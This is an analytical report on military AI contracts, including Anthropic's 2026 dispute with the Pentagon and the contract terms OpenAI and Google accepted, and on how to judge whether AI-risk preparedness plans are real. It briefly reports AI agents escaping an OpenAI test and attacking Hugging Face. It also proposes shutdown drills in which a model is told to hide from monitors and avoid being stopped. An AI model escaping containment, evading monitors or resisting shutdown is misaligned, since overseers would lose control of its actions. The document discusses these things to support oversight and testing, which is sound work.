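The same month, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI and Google accepted the principle of "any lawful use" and negotiated other protections. OpenAI published its wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware quoted parts of Google's contract.

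| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use | No "independently" directing them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety settings | Trains the model but cannot intervene once the Pentagon is using it | Keeps "full discretion" | Must help to adjust them at the government's request |
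| If the Pentagon disagrees | Would help it move to another supplier | Can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms | Has no right to veto lawful operational decisions |

OpenAI's weapons clause may prohibit very little, because it applies only where law or policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI relies more on keeping its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A drone does need one if an enemy has jammed its radio link, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a data centre. In that case, OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff would have to catch the misuse.

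OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to current law and policy even if they change later. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded that this appears to be wrong. The published wording gives them some support. The passage on testing cites the 2023 version of the directive, but the sentence on human control refers to whatever law or policy "requires", without a date. A supplier that wants to keep today's standard should copy it into the contract in full and state that later changes do not weaken it.

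Google's clause is even weaker, because "should not" is closer to advice than to a prohibition. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios.

Both companies used to have stricter public policies. OpenAI's usage rules banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. In April 2026, more than 580 of its employees signed a letter against the classified deal, but Google went ahead with it. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff had lost much of their influence. Google still turns down some military work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build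 voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

OpenAI's July principles for national security partnerships do not rule out targeting. They require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration, but not about every action. A drone that searched ten square kilometres for tanks for an hour, and chose which to hit, might meet that requirement even though it is an autonomous weapon. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI described the principles as consistent with its earlier promise that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. That is hard to accept unless the promise covered only weapons without limits set by people.

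### Checking what the customer does

Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), its limits on military use were purely contractual, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model, Claude. The government version of Claude gave requests risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them. OpenAI's cloud arrangement should let it see more, because it runs the filters itself.

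Outsiders can check very little in either case. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Neither side has released the full final text.

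A camera maker cannot see how its cameras are used after they ship. It can require the drone manufacturer to record how each weapon selected its targets and to let an independent auditor with security clearance read the records. If the manufacturer breaks the terms, the camera maker can stop deliveries and updates, but it cannot recall cameras that are already at the front.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

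American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model authorised for classified work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. The California court found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them and kept two.

In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for objecting to the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law did not yet prohibit it. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said today's models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

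The dispute then moved quickly:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI signs its classified agreement |
| Early March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sues in two courts |
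| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on one designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out the contradiction in treating Claude as both a security risk and essential to national security.

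By early May the Pentagon had classified agreements in place with seven other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. Okaz reported that the work would include planning operations and targeting weapons more precisely.

The two courts applied different laws and interpreted the facts differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude in military systems, but conceded that the company did not have the access to do so. The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic days after calling it a threat.

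The Washington court held that the law at issue depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates that changed it. ABC News reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

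For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in defence work, though other federal agencies can still buy it. Some contractors may have to identify and report where they use Claude. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

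The case was still open in late November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers say such requests for a rehearing are generally unlikely to succeed, but they think this one has a better chance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

The Pentagon's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because it forbade uses such as battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two restrictions in the California court's account. Even so, Anthropic joined other signatories of the White House's AI accord at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, CNA reported.

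Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its stock market value was almost $2 trillion in November, and its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, although it told the court that the designation could cost it far more. A small supplier with one military customer might not survive the same dispute. Before negotiations begin, it should decide which limits it would insist on even if that meant losing the contract, and how it would then hand over the work.

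### Whether companies should set the limits

Michael argued that no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a government. Some critics of military AI also worry about corporate power. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies were making decisions in warfare that belong to states.

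Michael had practical objections too. Anthropic offered exceptions for particular cases, such as a drone swarm, but he said he could not predict every use over the next 20 years, SecurityWeek reported. He also feared that Claude might refuse a request in the middle of an operation, when the Pentagon had no alternative, according to Fortune (2026).

The reply is that a government's right to decide how it fights does not oblige any particular company to supply it. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lawfare argued that ordinary procurement law already allowed this. Manufacturers also know things about their products that customers may not, so a company's statement that its model is too unreliable to choose targets is at least partly a safety warning. Congress has passed few specific limits on autonomous weapons, so relying on existing law leaves much of the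 decision to the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says it supports legislation on these uses.

The Pentagon had its strongest argument while it depended on one supplier, because that supplier's refusal could stop an operation. Now that seven other companies are under contract, it needs Anthropic's agreement much less. Its fear of a sudden refusal is still reasonable, but a supplier can reduce it by testing the model on the customer's tasks beforehand and relying on audited contract terms for whatever the tests don't cover. Neither that fear nor dependence on one supplier justifies punishing a company that stated its limits openly and offered to help with the handover.

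### A seven-year contract for drone cameras

A change in the law can disrupt a contract that both sides are happy with. Suppose a company makes cameras that recognise vehicles and people. A foreign drone manufacturer offers it a contract from January 2027 to December 2033 that would bring in £6m a year in profit, or £42m in total. Pilots steer the drones today, but the manufacturer may make them autonomous.

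If a treaty agreed in 2028 applied from the end of August 2031, the company's country might have ratified it while the customer's had not. The company could then be unable to deliver cameras it had promised, lose the last 28 months of profit (£14m) and owe the customer £10m in damages. Under Mosca's timing rule, devised for encryption, a seven-year commitment is too long unless the company can change it or withdraw.

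Three clauses would help, at made-up but plausible prices:

| Clause | What it provides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use limit | The customer may not use the cameras to select people as targets, and must keep records that an auditor can read | £1m in a lower price |
| Right to renegotiate | If a treaty, law or export rule changes, the two sides have 90 days to agree new terms. After that, either can leave without paying damages | £2m in a lower price |
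| Updatable software | The company can change what the cameras do and deliver the new version under the same contract | £3m for engineering, extra memory and new tests |

All three would cost £6m, a seventh of the profit. The right to renegotiate saves £10m in damages if there is a ban, so it is financially worth buying if the chance of a ban is above 20%. With that right in place, updatable software would also save the £14m of profit, but only if the treaty banned targeting people and still allowed the camera to find vehicles. The software pays for itself if the chance of such a treaty is above about 21%.

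The United States and Russia can still block a treaty in Geneva, so the company might reasonably put both chances lower. If it does, it should ask for a four-year contract with an option to renew for three more. The first term would end in December 2030, after the treaty text is due and before a ban is likely to apply. If there is a 10% chance the customer would not renew, this costs £1.8m on average (10% of £18m), slightly less than the right to renegotiate.

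The clause limiting the camera's use does little to protect the company from a new law, because an export authority may care more about what the camera can do than what the customer has promised. The clause is still worth including because the drones could be used to hunt people as soon as next year, whatever happens at the talks in Geneva. A customer that rejects it may be planning to use them that way.

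The software clause needs careful drafting, because deleting the camera's ability to recognise people could make the drone more dangerous. The drone might use that ability to call off an attack when civilians are near. A better update would let it recognise people only for that purpose. The customer should test each update and then install it itself, because the Washington court counted Anthropic's ability to send updates against the company.

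### What investors can exclude

Many funds already refuse to invest in companies that make weapons banned by treaty. The European Union's disclosure rules for sustainable investment have listed anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons as "controversial weapons". Autonomous weapons are not on that list, and no treaty defines them, so an investor that wants to exclude them has to write its own definition.

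A fund that excluded every company connected with autonomous weapons might have to sell Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which make up a large part of many portfolios. A fund that excluded only companies earning more than 5% of their revenue from such weapons could keep all four, but it could also keep a camera maker that earned 4% from drones that hunt people. A more precise rule would exclude companies that make weapons designed to select people as targets, or parts designed for that purpose, whatever share of revenue those products bring in.

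Selling shares also transfers them to someone who may care less. An investor that keeps its shares can ask the camera maker whether its contracts limit targeting and who audits the records, and can vote against directors who won't answer. Some investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network, also supported Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

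## Judging whether preparation is real

Directors, investors and legislators usually have to judge a plan for AI risks before any emergency has tested it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke concluded that organisations often write disaster plans to reassure people, even when they have little idea how to deal with the danger. He called such plans "fantasy documents".

One of Clarke's cases was the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The companies promised to have equipment at the scene within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in March 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service with its gear unloaded, and it took about 14 hours to arrive. He also examined American plans for surviving a nuclear war, which compared such a war to natural disasters that officials already knew how to handle.

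Clarke thought the planners might sincerely believe their own documents, because nobody had the experience to contradict them. People planning for superintelligence are in the same position, so the detail and confidence of a plan are weak evidence that it would work.

### Seven tests of a plan

An assessor can learn more by asking for evidence that is hard to produce unless somebody has done the work:

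| Test | Evidence to ask for | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The names of the owner and a deputy, who can both describe their duties without notes | A committee, or "senior management" |
| Money | Last year's spending and the number of posts with people in them | An approved budget that nobody has spent |
| Authority to stop something | The written power, and a record of the last time somebody used it | The owner can only advise the person who would lose money by stopping |
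| Triggers with dates | The threshold, the latest reading and the deadline for acting | A promise to "keep the matter under review" |
| A rehearsal that changed the plan | The versions from before and after, with the differences marked | A report that praises the participants |
| Outside checking | A report by somebody whose pay does not depend on the result, and proof of what the organisation then fixed | A self-assessment, or a list of accepted recommendations that nobody has carried out |
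| Survival after staff leave | A new member of staff carrying out part of the plan from the written instructions | Work stops when one person leaves or gets busy |

A small firm can pass with a page of notes and a dated record of switching its agents off. A large developer needs much more, and the last test is especially important for it, since OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in the same month that both of the team's leaders resigned.

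In an emergency, several parts of a plan have to work at once, so averaging the results would be a mistake. Somebody has to notice the problem, know that it is their job, have the authority to act and have the staff to do it. If each of these has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all four work is only about 66%. If three are certain to work but nobody has the authority to act, the plan will always fail, even though the average is 75%.

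### The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme

The Pentagon's programme is a good test case because outside auditors have examined it. In 2021 the department set out six tenets for responsible AI, covering areas including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and in 2022 it published a plan to put them into practice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the programme on 14 October 2026.

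GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials explained that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the responsible division from organising meetings. These are the programme's results on the seven tests:

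| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Partial pass | The chief digital and AI officer is in charge, but the council has no charter setting out its members' duties |
| Money | Fail | In February 2026 only three of the division's ten authorised posts had anyone in them, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others |
| Authority to stop something | Fail | The tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction |
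| Triggers with dates | Fail | The council has no fixed schedule even for its own meetings |
| A rehearsal that changed the plan | Fail | The gap in meetings was an unplanned test, and the council started again without fixing the cause |
| Outside checking | Pass for the checking, doubtful for the response | Auditors published their findings, but older recommendations are still open |
| Survival after staff leave | Fail | The council stopped when a few people were busy |

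The third result applies only to this programme. An autonomous weapon must also pass the reviews in Directive 3000.09, and the reviewers can reject it.

Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* gives inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as an example of what the council is meant to resolve. Without the council, one unit might take "real-time monitoring" of a targeting tool to mean hourly checks, while another might take it to mean monthly ones.

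GAO also surveyed officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six had identified risks in using their project in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. The ten selected projects cannot represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets.

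The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's new recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staff shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report. Its earlier record is more worrying. The DoD Inspector General found that two directives defining the AI office's role were still drafts in June 2024, two years after the office opened. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department make somebody responsible for identifying its AI workforce. That recommendation is still open, and GAO has now suggested that Congress order the department to act on it.

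Defence secretary Pete Hegseth might reply that he wants the programme to be small. In January he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. Leaders are entitled to decide that a safeguard is not worth the delay, but they should close it openly. A programme that continues mostly in name is worse than a closed one in one respect, because people elsewhere in the department may assume that somebody is checking. GAO also sees little trade-off between safeguards and speed, because it thinks responsible practices help the military adopt AI faster.

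### Grading the AI companies

No public auditor examines AI developers in this way. The nearest thing is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing and safety frameworks to whistleblower protection.

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade.

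The area called "existential safety" is the closest to planning for loss of control. The experts looked at each company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its monitoring of the models its own staff use, its safety research and its support for researchers elsewhere. Companies did worse here than in any other area:

| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
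| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F |

One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Anthropic's higher overall grade comes from areas such as openness about its models, so a reader worried about loss of control could miss the most relevant result by looking only at the average.

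The experts' comments are often more useful than the grades because they address particular tests of a plan. One test is whether anyone has the authority to stop something. The experts found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. Another test is whether outsiders check the work, and they found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing one model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. Outside testing that late would not protect anyone from a model that caused harm before release.

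Critics have good reasons to be cautious about the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also favour companies that cooperate with the institute, one by endorsing its petition on superintelligence and the other by answering its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

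A more serious problem is that the experts relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, so a secretive company with good safeguards could score worse than an open one with weaker safeguards. The institute acknowledges this and says it also has to assume that official reports are truthful. Four companies (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the survey, and an F for one of them may partly mean that outsiders don't know what it does.

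The attack on Hugging Face began less than six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. OpenAI had just ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it ran such a broad range of tests, and the agents escaped from one of those tests. The incident shows that a company can test for many dangers without containing the tests properly. One incident cannot discredit the index, which had also given OpenAI a D+ for existential safety.

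### What a preparedness score predicted about Covid

Nobody can yet check whether companies with better grades cope better with a loss of control, but researchers have checked a similar index for pandemics. In October 2019, shortly before Covid appeared, two American organisations published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100. The average was 40.2, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared* (2019). The World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020) reported that the United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Covid later killed more than a million Americans and more than 200,000 Britons.

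Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 20 studies that compared the scores with what happened. Twelve looked at death rates. Seven of them found that countries with higher scores had *more* deaths, three found fewer and three found no clear link. (One study counts twice because its result reversed after 2021.) Researchers have several explanations for the disagreement:

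- Timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of +0.52, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). By July 2021 they went with fewer (−0.55).
- Counting. Well-prepared countries record more of their Covid deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no clear link between scores and reported deaths after 300 days. With corrections for missing deaths and for age, a 10% higher score went with a death rate about 10% lower, though this only just reached statistical significance.
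- Age and bad luck. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in the countries with high scores.
- Wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted deaths above the normal level in 59 countries, which avoids most of the recording problem. Higher scores went with fewer of these deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly vanished when they compared countries at a similar level of economic development.

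Correcting for age and poor records makes the index look better, but comparing similar countries makes it look worse, because the score may largely reflect how rich and well run a country is. The study by Jang and colleagues and the one on data completeness also used the 2021 edition, which came out during the pandemic, so they don't test the index as a forecast.

The GHS Index's makers replied that a high rank never meant a country was ready. They pointed out in *The U.S. and COVID-19* that the United States had scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th for access to healthcare. This is a fair defence of the detailed scores, although there are so many that someone can always find a weak one afterwards. It is less persuasive as a defence of the overall score, which placed a country with those weaknesses first.

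A single score also could not show whether Britain acted on the lessons of its rehearsals. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic in 2016, produced 22 recommendations. According to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, eight were still incomplete in Scotland when Covid arrived, including those on fitting protective equipment properly and expanding social care.

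The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* concludes that better preparation would have avoided some of the pandemic's human and financial cost. The inquiry wants governments to publish the lessons of each exercise within three months and a plan of action within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. An AI company could adopt the same deadlines now.

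### Why success can look like waste

Successful preparation may have no visible result. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government spent about $100 billion on the problem. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded the danger had been a hoax.

Critics of the Y2K repairs could point to Italy, which had done much less than the United States and also had little trouble. Defenders answered that such countries depended less on computers and could install corrections that suppliers had already developed for more cautious customers. Faults that the repairs missed could do harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But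 this case doesn't establish that $100 billion was the right amount to spend on repairs.

A period without incidents is only weak evidence that a plan works. A firm might have a 2% chance of a serious AI incident each year, and a plan that would halve that chance if it worked. Over ten years, the firm has a 90% chance of avoiding an incident if the plan works and an 82% chance if it is useless. A director who initially thought the plan equally likely to work or be useless should, after ten years without an incident, put the chance that it works at only 53%.

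Comparing many firms would help. Among 1,000 firms with a working plan and 1,000 without, one would expect about ten incidents a year in the first group and 20 in the second, a difference that is usually large enough to notice. But the firms would have to be alike in other ways, which is hard to arrange, as wealthy countries' pandemic scores show. No such comparison is possible for superintelligence, because there is only one world to observe.

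### Measures that help in the meantime

An assessor can still measure parts of the response that happen often, or that staff can make happen:

| Measure | Why it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a planted fault, such as a harmless order outside an agent's permissions | Tests detection without waiting for an emergency | Staff know the date in advance |
| Time to stop every running copy of an agent | Tests authority and access together | The drill leaves out the systems that are hardest to stop |
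| Share of recommendations carried out by their deadline | Shows whether the organisation learns | Managers close the easy ones or reword the rest |
| Faults found and fixed before they did harm | Gives credit for prevention | Teams count trivial faults |
| Near-misses reported | Gives early warning | A fall may mean that people have stopped reporting |

Detection deserves particular attention. Jang and colleagues found that, of the six parts of the pandemic index, only early detection and a country's "risk environment", which includes its political stability, were significantly linked to fewer deaths. A correlation among 59 countries is only weak evidence about AI, but the Hugging Face attack also suggests that detection matters, since OpenAI took eight days to get an alert.

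Drills also need repeating. If a hospital stops its agents on time in ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could be as high as about one in four, because a hospital with that rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time. After thirty successes in a row, it could be only as high as about one in ten. The assessor should choose the dates and include a night shift.

None of these measures shows whether a plan would work against an AI system that was trying to defeat it. Stopping a cooperative agent in four minutes tests only the staff and the switch. An assessor of a frontier developer should therefore ask for a harder drill, in which a separate team instructs a model in a sealed test environment to hide from the monitors and avoid shutdown. The assessor should read the results before the company edits them.
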